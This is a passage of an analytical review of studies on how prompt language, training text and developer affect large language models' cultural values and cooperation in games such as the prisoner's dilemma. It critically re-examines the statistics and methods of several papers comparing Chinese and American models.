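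| Syllogisms | Judged arguments with valid logic but absurd conclusions, such as "cigarettes are healthy" | Rejected more often |
| Expected change | Estimated, for example, the chance that two fighting kindergarteners become lovers as adults | Higher |

The models' advice also matched their ratings. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favored an insurance slogan about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese and one about "your peace of mind" when prompted in English. When Lu and colleagues told the models in English to answer as an average person born and living in China, the answers came close to those the models gave in Chinese.

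In *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, Dolan (2026) reports that Lu and Zhang call the effects "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Psychologists usually measure such effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In studies of people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ, but here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it repeats the same task 100 times in each language. A consistent model has a small standard deviation, so even a slight difference between languages can count as large.

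*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that ChatGPT-4o rated a friend's depression at 68.2 points when the description was in English and 66.7 when it was in Chinese. The standard deviations were about 4, so the 1.5-point gap gives a d of about 0.4, slightly below a medium effect. The model's readiness to recommend a therapist differed more, at 81 points in English and 72 in Chinese, a d of about 1.5. The difference in recommendations could matter to someone asking for advice, but the difference in depression ratings probably would not.

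### The re-test

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that Lu and colleagues used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task. Repeating a question 100 times does not make up for having few questions. If a task has four questions, all four will shift in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The agreement among seven tasks is better evidence, since chance would rarely produce it.

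Sun and Wang also complain that Lu and colleagues did not release their questions or prompts. Sun and Wang wrote new ones and gave them to eight newer models, four American and four Chinese.

| Experiment | Questions per language | Overall language effect | Models that differed between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people or relationships improve? | 60 | None | DeepSeek and Qwen, slightly |
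| Personality or circumstances? | 30 | None | Qwen (d = 0.54); GPT and ERNIE the other way (about 0.2) |
| Syllogisms | 30 | None | None |
| How will a relationship develop? | 30 | None | GPT and Kimi |
| Overlapping circles | 4 | Not reported | ERNIE, as in the original study |

In the first experiment, the average answers in the two languages differed by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a sentence about how people grow and change raised the answers by 0.165, about thirty times the difference between the languages.

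The re-test is weaker evidence against the original finding than it looks from these numbers, because it differs from the original study in ways that could hide a language effect. Sun and Wang present their first experiment as a replacement for the three agreement scales, but the example they print asks how likely two people in conflict are to get on better, and a collectivist need not be more optimistic about that than an individualist. In the second experiment, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, and Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction makes answers in English resemble those in Chinese. The printed instructions also tell models not to assume anything about a character's cultural background.

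Sun and Wang further argue that the original differences may come from "more collectivist-themed texts in Chinese corpora" rather than from cultural cognition. That is an objection to calling a model collectivist, but the prompt-language version of the claim proposes the same explanation. Lu and colleagues also attribute the differences to training text, though neither team examined a corpus.

The journal that published the original study declined the critique on the grounds that it did not challenge the conclusions strongly enough. Lu and Zhang do not seem to have answered it directly. In Dolan's article, they advise caution in generalising beyond the two models they tested, though they expect similar patterns in other models. The agreement scales, which bear most directly on the claim about individualism, still need to be re-tested faithfully on current models.

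### Advice on family, marriage and work

Models may express different values when they answer a questionnaire than when they advise a user. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts were in English or the user's own language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

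The table gives the average score for all three models.

| Country and local language | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| China (Chinese) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia (Russian) | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
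| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

The same English prompts with no country named scored 4.23 in the American baseline, so the models' advice was most individualist in English, as the claim predicts. But in seven of the eight other languages the difference was only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, and German lowered the score as much as Portuguese did, although Germany is hardly a collectivist country. Only Hindi made a large difference, and naming India in English had nearly the same effect, so the models may have taken Hindi as a sign that the user was Indian.

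When both the English and local-language prompts named the country, the direction of the language effect depended on the model, as in the prisoner's dilemmas. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice did not differ significantly between the two.

Jeripity Venkata found that the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values overall. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. By country, the gap ranged from 1.85 for Nigeria to −0.43 for Japan, where the advice seemed more collectivist than the population. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned an outdated stereotype of Japan.

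These gaps depend on questionable survey scores. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs, and converted each country's average answer to the same scale from 1 to 5. Several countries score exactly 1 or 5. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to averages at the very end of the survey's scale, but that would require every respondent in the country to choose the same extreme answer, so a scaling error seems more likely.

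The Japanese result is affected most, because Japan's yardstick is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas. No advice can score above 5, so the gap for those four can only be zero or negative. The advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68, almost the same as for Mexican (3.69) and Chinese (3.65) users, so the models did not treat Japan as unusually collectivist. Jeripity Venkata's example of the method also misstates India's value for women's careers. It gives 2.08, which is India's average over all five survey questions, while the table of values has 1.00.

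Jeripity Venkata proposes three possible causes but doesn't test them. English web text may be individualist, especially self-help books and relationship forums. Post-training raters may come mostly from individualist societies, and users from those societies may reward individualist advice. Only the first cause concerns pretraining text. Jeripity Venkata also points to Claude's written principles, which favor personal autonomy, and to Gemini's broader multilingual training.

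The one clear exception to the individualist pattern was advice about challenging a manager, where the models tended to recommend caution. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to human-resources guides and management forums. If that is right, the kind of text mattered more than its language, much as it does for game theory under the subject-matter version.

### How researchers calculate fit with a country

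Many studies ask how closely a model's answers match those of people in a particular country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models state what percentage of answers each option should get, then compared those percentages with the World Values Survey:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{WD(\text{model}_q,\ \text{people}_q)}{N_q-1}\right)$$

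Q is the set of questions and N is the number of options for a question. WD is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 when the two distributions match exactly.

A model can get a high score without closely matching people's answers. Suppose that 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of people choose the four options of a question. A model that chooses each option 25 percent of the time is 0.5 steps away and scores 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model that reverses the percentages, to 40, 30, 20 and 10, still scores 0.67.

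Liu and colleagues tested eight models in eight languages. The table gives average fit for two countries.

| Instruction | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real survey results | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

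Using the local language improved fit in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons, which supports the prompt-language version, but the improvement was small. For China, fit rose from 0.812 to 0.837, which on a four-option question means the model's answers moved about 0.07 of a step closer to Chinese people's answers. Stating percentages is also partly a test of knowledge, because a model could report accurately how Chinese people answer without its own advice or moves reflecting those views.

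Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, had ten models pick one answer to each of 63 questions in 11 languages. They tested the effect of the prompt language separately from that of an explicit instruction to answer from a country's perspective. Both changed the answers, but the instruction brought them closer to those of people in that country than the language did. Giving the instruction in the country's language worked no better than giving it in English. Liu and colleagues found that the two effects added up, perhaps because they asked models for percentages rather than a single answer.

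Whatever the language, the models' answers in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This partly fits the whole-model version, but three of those countries do not mainly speak English. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on social tolerance. Post-training could easily produce such answers, and they will best match countries where people answer the same way. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) likewise found that most of the eight models they tested were closest to the United States by default. They also found that the models had trouble matching China, even though two of them came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

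*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on 101 survey questions across 13 combinations of language and country. Naming a country often changed the models' answers substantially, but not always towards the answers of people who live there.

### Skill in a language and local values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that write a language better have also absorbed more of its speakers' norms, using Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English. They asked models to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, counted the imagined answers for and against, and correlated the results with real surveys across many topics.

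Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local values more closely in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, this held only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values less closely. The published version of the paper adds the OLMo models, whose results were also inconsistent.

The models' answers matched public opinion poorly everywhere, with correlations of about 0.4 at best. Opinions in different countries mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95, so people in almost any other country would be a better guide to Danish opinion than one of these models prompted in Danish.

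Part of the problem is that the models' answers are noisy. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeated the questions in different words, the models' answers agreed with each other less than repeated samples of people do (0.66 to 0.84). The correlation between a model and a survey cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A model with a reliability of 0.3 and a survey with one of 0.75 could therefore not correlate above about 0.47, even if the model's underlying values matched perfectly. Consistency predicted a good match better than language skill did.

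Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models matched American values better than local ones. Five of the six models did in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. A model that applied American norms in every language should have shown the same bias in all three.

### Moral foundations in eight languages

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, asked whether models impose English norms on other languages. Aksoy gave four older models a questionnaire with 36 statements about six moral concerns, 100 times in each of eight languages. The answers differed significantly between languages and between models, and Aksoy concluded that the models adapt to each language instead.

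The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Results in English did not differ significantly from those in most other languages on most of the six concerns, as one would expect if the models applied English norms everywhere. The argument that the models do not impose English norms therefore rests on differences among the other languages.

Those differences seem to be only partly differences in values. The table shows how much the average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed from the languages Aksoy classes as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) to the others (Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi).

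| Concern | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.37 | −0.63 | −0.84 | −0.45 |
| Equality | +0.48 | +0.08 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| Proportionality | −0.04 | −0.92 | −0.60 | −0.45 |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | −0.57 | −0.47 | −0.69 |
| Authority | +0.22 | −0.34 | −0.27 | −0.68 |
| Purity | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.19 |

Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 scored lower on everything in the non-Western languages. They agreed less both that people should share equally and that rewards should match contributions, although these principles often conflict. A general tendency to agree less with statements is a simpler explanation than a different morality. Scores for loyalty to one's group, the concern closest to collectivism, fell in all four models, whereas the prompt-language version of the hypothesis would predict a rise in languages such as Chinese and Arabic.

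### How a questionnaire can create values

A tendency to agree can also make a model look collectivist. Agreeing with either of the sample statements that MIT Sloan quotes from Lu and colleagues' scales counts as collectivism. A model that agreed more readily with any statement in Chinese would therefore seem more collectivist in Chinese. Researchers can check for this by adding statements where agreement counts against collectivism, such as one about putting one's own plans before the group's.

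Models also sometimes favor the first option listed, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté note in their review of earlier work. Suppose a model's real answers average 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the list starts with "strongly agree", which counts as 5. If the model picks the first option regardless of the question 5 percent of the time in English and 20 percent in Hindi, its averages become 3.1 and 3.4. This gap of 0.3 comes from the order of the options rather than from values, and it is as large as many of the language differences above.

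Liu and colleagues shuffled the options and found that each model's fit with different countries hardly changed (correlations of 0.97 or higher). This suggests that option order has little effect on which countries a model resembles most. It is weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable, because the correlation would still be 1 if shuffling raised or lowered fit equally for every country.

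When a model that would normally decline or say that it depends is forced to choose, small changes in wording can also decide its answer. Aksoy's prompt required models to choose an option and banned words such as "cannot" and "however". Without such pressure, survey questions often draw neutral or safety-trained responses, as Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) point out in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They therefore turned the questions into everyday dilemmas and measured the probability that the model gave to each choice.

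Translation can change the meaning of a question. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports how seven models rated humans and AI systems on qualities such as creativity. In English, the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive and AI systems as more productive, but neither difference was significant in Chinese. Translating the Chinese terms back into English showed that only these two had changed meaning. "Emotionally perceptive" had become closer to "considerate", and "productive" closer to "efficient".

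Some scoring formulas magnify small changes. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey, which many of these studies use, has 24 questions on cultural values, and *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) explains that each of its six scores depends on only four of them. The formula for individualism is

$$\text{individualism} = 35(m_4 - m_1) + 35(m_9 - m_6) + C$$

Each m is the average answer to a question about the ideal job, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of little or no importance). The questions concern time for personal life (m₁), job security (m₄), interesting work (m₆) and a job that family and friends respect (m₉). Researchers can choose the constant C freely, as *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) notes, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

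Hofstede designed the formula for group averages, which change gradually. A model that always gives the same answer behaves like a single respondent. If it rates job security 3 instead of 2 in one language, its individualism score rises by 35 points, about a third of the range that countries usually cover.

### Do the answers predict moves in games?

Even a reliable questionnaire may predict little about cooperation with strangers. Hofstede's four questions are about what people want from a job, and most of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas are about conflicts between personal wishes and family expectations. In one, family loyalty means keeping quiet about a relative who is harming outsiders. In the large analysis of human data by Spadaro and colleagues, collectivism did not predict cooperation.

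Models may also lack stable values for a questionnaire to measure. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, warns that models' behavior undermines a basic assumption of such tests, that values stay the same across situations. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' decisions in moral dilemmas with the questionnaire values of people who answered the same dilemmas in their own languages. It reports few significant links, and these varied between languages. The comparison did not include the models' own stated values.

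The slogan test by Lu and colleagues comes closer, because the same models gave both the ratings and the advice, and the two agreed. But recommending a slogan involves no sacrifice like the points a model gives up when it cooperates in a game.

None of the questionnaire studies described here also had its models play a social dilemma. However, Jeripity Venkata's audit and the 2026 prisoner's dilemma experiments by Huynh and colleagues used related models, which allows a rough comparison across developers. If models cooperate more in languages where they give more collectivist advice, Claude should cooperate more in Chinese than in English, Gemini should cooperate less, and GPT should hardly change.

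| Model family | Advice in the local language, compared with English | Cooperation in Chinese, compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | More collectivist | 16 points higher |
| Gemini | More individualist | No difference |
| GPT | No significant difference | 25 points lower |

Only Claude fits, and it cooperated 17 points less in Vietnamese than in English. The comparison is weak evidence either way because the games used smaller models than the audit did, the advice scores average over nine countries, and the Chinese game prompt contained contradictory instructions.

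A proper test would give the same models the same questionnaire and games in many languages, then check whether each model cooperates more in the languages where its answers are more collectivist. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 independent pairs of scores. Five models in five languages would be too few, because they would give only 25 pairs, and pairs from the same model are not independent.

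Changing a model's stated values and watching its moves would be more informative. Dang and colleagues did the first half with three open models, adjusting their internal states to shift their answers along two cultural dimensions. Pushing a model along one dimension often moved it along the other, so an experimenter who made a model more collectivist would have to check what else had changed. If its answers shifted but its moves in a public goods game did not, questionnaires would be a poor guide to how models cooperate.

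## Comparing models from different developers and countries

If the main language of a corpus determined how models cooperate, models trained on more Chinese text should play differently from models trained almost entirely on English, regardless of the test language. So far, Chinese and American models do not differ clearly as groups. Models from the same country, and even successive models from one developer, differ far more from each other than the two groups do. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it might seem, because developers differ in much more than their training text, and the leading Chinese models probably learn mostly from English too.

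### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the widest comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas and three public goods games. The prompts described the payoffs in words, used neutral letters such as J and F for the options, and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. They also presented the payoffs as gains and gave the models no personality, which avoids two problems with the FAIRGAME prompts.

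Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| Developer | Models | Average cooperation (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60 | 39.3 to 71.5 |
| Alibaba (China) | 1 | 49 | 49.4 |
| Mistral (France) | 1 | 38 | 37.5 |
| Google | 6 | 35 | 8.3 to 56.8 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2 | 34 | 31.0 to 36.6 |
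| OpenAI | 8 | 30 | 1.5 to 53.7 |
| Meta | 1 | 20 | 19.9 |

Affonso concluded that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation, but did not test this formally because most developers had few models. The published rates support a weaker conclusion. The developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variation among the 25 models, but randomly assigning the models to groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Anthropic stands out most, because its four Sonnet and Opus models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time.

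Part of Anthropic's lead may come from more cooperative opponents. The nine most capable models, including those four, played only against fixed strategies such as always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1 percent after a defection. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku's cooperation rate after the first round would have risen from about 37 to 51 percent, closing nearly half the gap with Opus. This probably overstates the effect of the opponents, since tit-for-tat cooperates more with players who cooperate.

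All three Chinese models were in the group of 16. They averaged 39 percent, compared with 28 percent for the group's 12 American models. The whole-model version predicts a difference in this direction. But the American models ranged from 1.5 to 57 percent, and with only three Chinese models, chance could easily produce an 11-point gap. In the 2026 games that Huynh and colleagues ran in English, Qwen3 cooperated 25 to 34 points less than the GPT, Gemini and Grok models and only 5 points more than Claude.

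### Successive models from one developer

The same developer's models can change a great deal from one version to the next.

| Model line | Versions | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Mini | 4o, 4.1, 5 | 50.3, 38.5, 6.3 |
| GPT Nano | 4.1, 5 | 15.1, 1.5 |
| GPT, full size | 4.1, 5.3, 5.4 | 53.7, 23.0, 48.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3, 28.5, 56.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 3, 3.1 | 56.2, 35.7 |
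| Claude Sonnet | 4.5, 4.6 | 69.0, 70.9 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6 | 70.4, 71.5 |

Affonso describes cooperation as falling across generations of OpenAI's models and rising across Google's. That holds for the small GPT models and Gemini Flash, but cooperation fell and then mostly recovered in the full-size GPT models, and Gemini Pro became less cooperative. The estimates for the larger models are less certain because each played each opponent only once per game.

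Changes in language composition probably did not cause swings of 40 or 50 points. Takase and Honda estimate that English's share of the pretraining text is only about 4 percentage points lower in Qwen 3 than in Qwen 2.5. If other developers change their language mix as slowly, the cause must be something else, such as post-training, model size or a different selection of English text.

Game theory texts alone don't explain the differences either. The textbook advice is to defect in a known last round, and some models did. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and last round, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47 percent to 1.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 56 percent of the time in both rounds, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. All these models were presumably trained on the same standard texts, so they must differ in how readily they apply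 them. In explaining its moves, GPT-5 Nano used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Opus, and Opus used "fairness" over twenty times as often as GPT-5 Nano.

Affonso suggests that shared pretraining text makes all the models similarly good at competitive and coordination games, and that each developer's post-training then determines how much they cooperate. This fits the results, but all 25 models had been through post-training, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two stages. Post-training methods also don't fully explain Anthropic's high cooperation rates. Its two Haiku models presumably went through similar training to its other models, yet they cooperated about 40 percent of the time, much like GPT-4.1 Mini.

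### Four Chinese developers

In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested Chinese models from four developers by having them write strategies instead of choosing moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-5.4 Mini converted them all into code. Each simulation run started with four players of each attitude. Players who earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another player, until all the players had the same attitude. Every condition had 500 runs.

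The experiment tested four models with three styles of prompt, for a total of 12 conditions. In 6 of them, cooperative strategies took over more often than any other kind, compared with 9 of 12 in earlier experiments with Western models. The difference was not significant (p = 0.21), but this is weak evidence that the two groups are the same, because reliably telling a rate of 50 percent from 75 percent would take about 55 independent conditions per group.

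The count also depended on which model converted the strategies into code. When DeepSeek V4 converted 8 of every 75 strategies again, the Chinese total rose from 6 to 9, the same as the Western one. The count changes this easily because cooperative and neutral strategies nearly always cooperate with each other, so they earn almost the same and which one takes over is often down to chance. For Kimi K2.5 with the direct prompt, each type won 49 percent of the runs. The Western models had also converted their own strategies, so their coding skill could have affected the earlier total.

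The rate of aggressive takeovers is a more stable measure, because changing the converter shifted it by only a few points. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an aggressive takeover.

| Model | Direct prompt | Game disguised as a real-world story | Model revises its own strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 21 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 18 | 13 |
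| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Average | 5 | 17 | 16 |

With the direct prompt, four Western models also averaged 5 percent, ranging from 2 to 14. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that cooperative tendencies depend on the developer rather than the country, since four of the six pairs of Chinese models differed significantly. But the ranking changes with the prompt. DeepSeek ranked highest for aggressive takeovers with the direct prompt and lowest when a story disguised the game.

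How often aggressive strategies take over is also a poor measure of how selfish a model is. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, and they earned so little that they almost never took over. In the story version, they cooperated some of the time, earned more and took over more often. The prompts also told the models which attitude to write for, so the experiment does not show which attitude they would choose. It did not test how these models play in Chinese either, because all the prompts were in English.

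### Stated values

Chinese and American models differ most clearly in what they say about values. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot with 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to 2 (individualist), GPT-4 scored 1.21 and ERNIE −0.89. In one dilemma, an engineer had to choose between a career-defining project and a team in trouble. GPT-4 advised her to protect her project, while ERNIE advised her to help the team. GPT-4 was also less accepting of hierarchy than ERNIE.

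Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report a similar contrast, with Western models ranking "Autonomy" first and Chinese models ranking "Harmony" first. They attribute it to both pretraining and later training on human feedback. Fenech-Borg and colleagues attribute the difference they found to the training text, but they compared only one American model, GPT-4, with one Chinese model, ERNIE Bot, and asked each question once. Their result is good evidence that these two models gave different advice, but much weaker evidence about Chinese and American models in general.

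A larger comparison found little difference between Chinese and American models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral questionnaire and 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They compared each model's priorities with those of thousands of people, using a score that is 1 for an identical pattern and 0 for an unrelated one. On the 19 questions, the models scored about 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin had no detectable effect on the gap.

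The moral questionnaire is a weaker measure than the 19 questions, because even the average of Chinese people's answers resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese people. Neither set of questions tests cooperation directly. Still, twenty models support a claim about countries much better than two would, and these results are consistent with a whole-model effect if the Chinese models also learn mostly from English.

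The choice of questions can also create a divide between models. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. They conclude that models reflect the values of the country that developed them. But their main comparison includes only statements on which the American and Chinese groups of models disagreed. If two groups disagree on 10 of 100 statements, the average difference between them is ten times as large over those 10 as over all 100.

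Across all the relevant statements, GPT scored 0.15 for individualism, Llama 0.35, and DeepSeek and Qwen both 0.13, on a scale from −2 to 2. The American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. GPT was much closer to the Chinese models than to Llama. DeepSeek also accepted hierarchy less than GPT did, the reverse of the human pattern, while Qwen fitted the Chinese pattern well. Negru and colleagues think such differences more likely come from post-training, because developers are unlikely to have deliberately slanted such large corpora. But a corpus can be slanted unintentionally, since adding more Chinese text changes which writers a model learns from.

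Some differences between models are the opposite of those between people. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave eight psychological tasks to American and Chinese systems. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 handled the text and image interpretation, and DALL-E 3 and iRAG generated the images. The researchers ran each task 100 times per system in English and in Chinese.

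| Measure | American system | Chinese system | Same direction as in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blaming the group or situation for a worker's lateness | 2.81 | 3.17 | Yes |
| Blaming the worker | 4.67 | 4.75 | No |
| Pairing things by relationship, such as a seagull with the sky | 8.10 | 6.04 | No |
| Wanting to feel excited | 4.00 | 4.65 | No |
| Objects named in a scene | 8.7 | 12.3 | Yes |
| Objects drawn in a landscape | 11.5 | 8.1 | No |

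Across all 18 comparisons, the difference between the systems matched the human pattern in 7, contradicted it in 9 and was absent in 2. Switching the prompt language matched the human pattern about as often, with 8 matches, 7 contradictions and 3 null results. Hu and colleagues call the result "machine culture" and suggest that overlapping web text and post-training blur the differences between corpora. The clearest sign of post-training is that ERNIE gave calm feelings the highest possible rating every time it was prompted in English. Those ratings look more like a cheerful assistant's than a Chinese or American person's.

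### Institutional dilemmas in Mandarin

Where officials are corrupt, people may write more tolerantly about bribes or tax evasion, and a model could learn this tolerance along with the language. Powdthavee (2026) tested this idea in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* by having six models rate dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. In the second of two studies, ratings differed more between languages on dilemmas with vague institutional stakes than on purely personal ones. But the differences between languages did not correlate significantly with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom (0.16). Excluding Chinese raised the correlation to 0.52, but Powdthavee decided to do this only after seeing the data.

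DeepSeek was modestly stricter than four American models on institutional dilemmas in Mandarin. A randomly chosen rating from the American models would be more permissive than one from DeepSeek about 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half. DeepSeek did not differ significantly from the others on institutional dilemmas in English or on personal dilemmas in Mandarin, which concerned matters such as fair division and loyalty.

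Powdthavee attributes this exploratory result to political content moderation. A general effect of Chinese norms should also have appeared in the personal dilemmas, whose subject matter is closer to that of the games. Pretraining could still explain the result if DeepSeek's corpus contains more official Chinese writing that condemns corruption.

### What else differs between developers

Regulation confounds any comparison between models from different countries. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese developers apply legal restrictions both in training and through filters on their online services. A tester who uses the online service may therefore measure the filter as well as the model.

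Some of these restrictions concern collective action. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models more often refused requests to mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. A model trained this way might also respond differently to a story about organising neighbours, even if its norms about sharing costs were no different. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) found that censorship by Western and Russian models, like that by Chinese ones, mostly followed the concerns of the provider's own country.

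One effect of prompt language on political answers also held across developers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Chinese prompts roughly tripled the odds of an answer that followed the Chinese state's framing, and the effect appeared in every model. The Chinese models also gave such answers more often than the other two did. In the prisoner's dilemmas, language had no such consistent effect across models.

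Developers also filter their data differently, so two corpora with the same share of English could contain very different amounts of economics, fiction or advice. They use different example answers and human judgements in post-training, and their models differ in size. Statistical adjustment can't remove the effects of these differences, because there are only a few developers and they differ in many ways at once. Outsiders also often don't know the values to adjust for, since few developers disclose the mix of languages in their data.

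Even with a perfect adjustment, the corpora would differ too little in their share of Chinese text. Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese makes up about 23 percent of Qwen 3's text and 3 percent of Llama 3.1's. Suppose a wholly Chinese corpus changed cooperation by 10 points, similar to the gap between groups of cities in one of the human experiments, and the effect grew in proportion to the Chinese share. Qwen and Llama would then be expected to differ by only 2 points. Cooperation had a standard deviation of about 18 points across the 12 American models that Affonso tested alongside the Chinese ones, so reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take over 1,200 models in each group.

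## Experiments that change the training text

Comparing different developers' models can't isolate the effect of training text, because the models differ in too many other ways. An experimenter can instead change only the training text of one model and see how its answers change. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the fullest work of this kind, reports six studies of how government-controlled news affects what models say about governments. The studies give good evidence that Chinese text can change a model's answers in Chinese, but they did not test how a model treats a partner in a game.

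### State media in training corpora

Waight and colleagues first checked whether state media appears in training corpora. They compared CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese documents, with two samples of state media. One contained state-scripted news articles, and the other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, explains the method. The researchers split each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored their similarity to those in the state articles from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. For two articles of equal length with no repeated runs, this means sharing one run in five, which rarely happens by chance.

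About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the amount from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was far higher on some topics, reaching 24 percent among documents that mention Communist Party plenums. Text that makes up a small part of a corpus can therefore be much of a model's training text on one subject. The same may be true of game theory, where textbook solutions are surely a tiny fraction of English text but could be most of the text that contains a payoff table.

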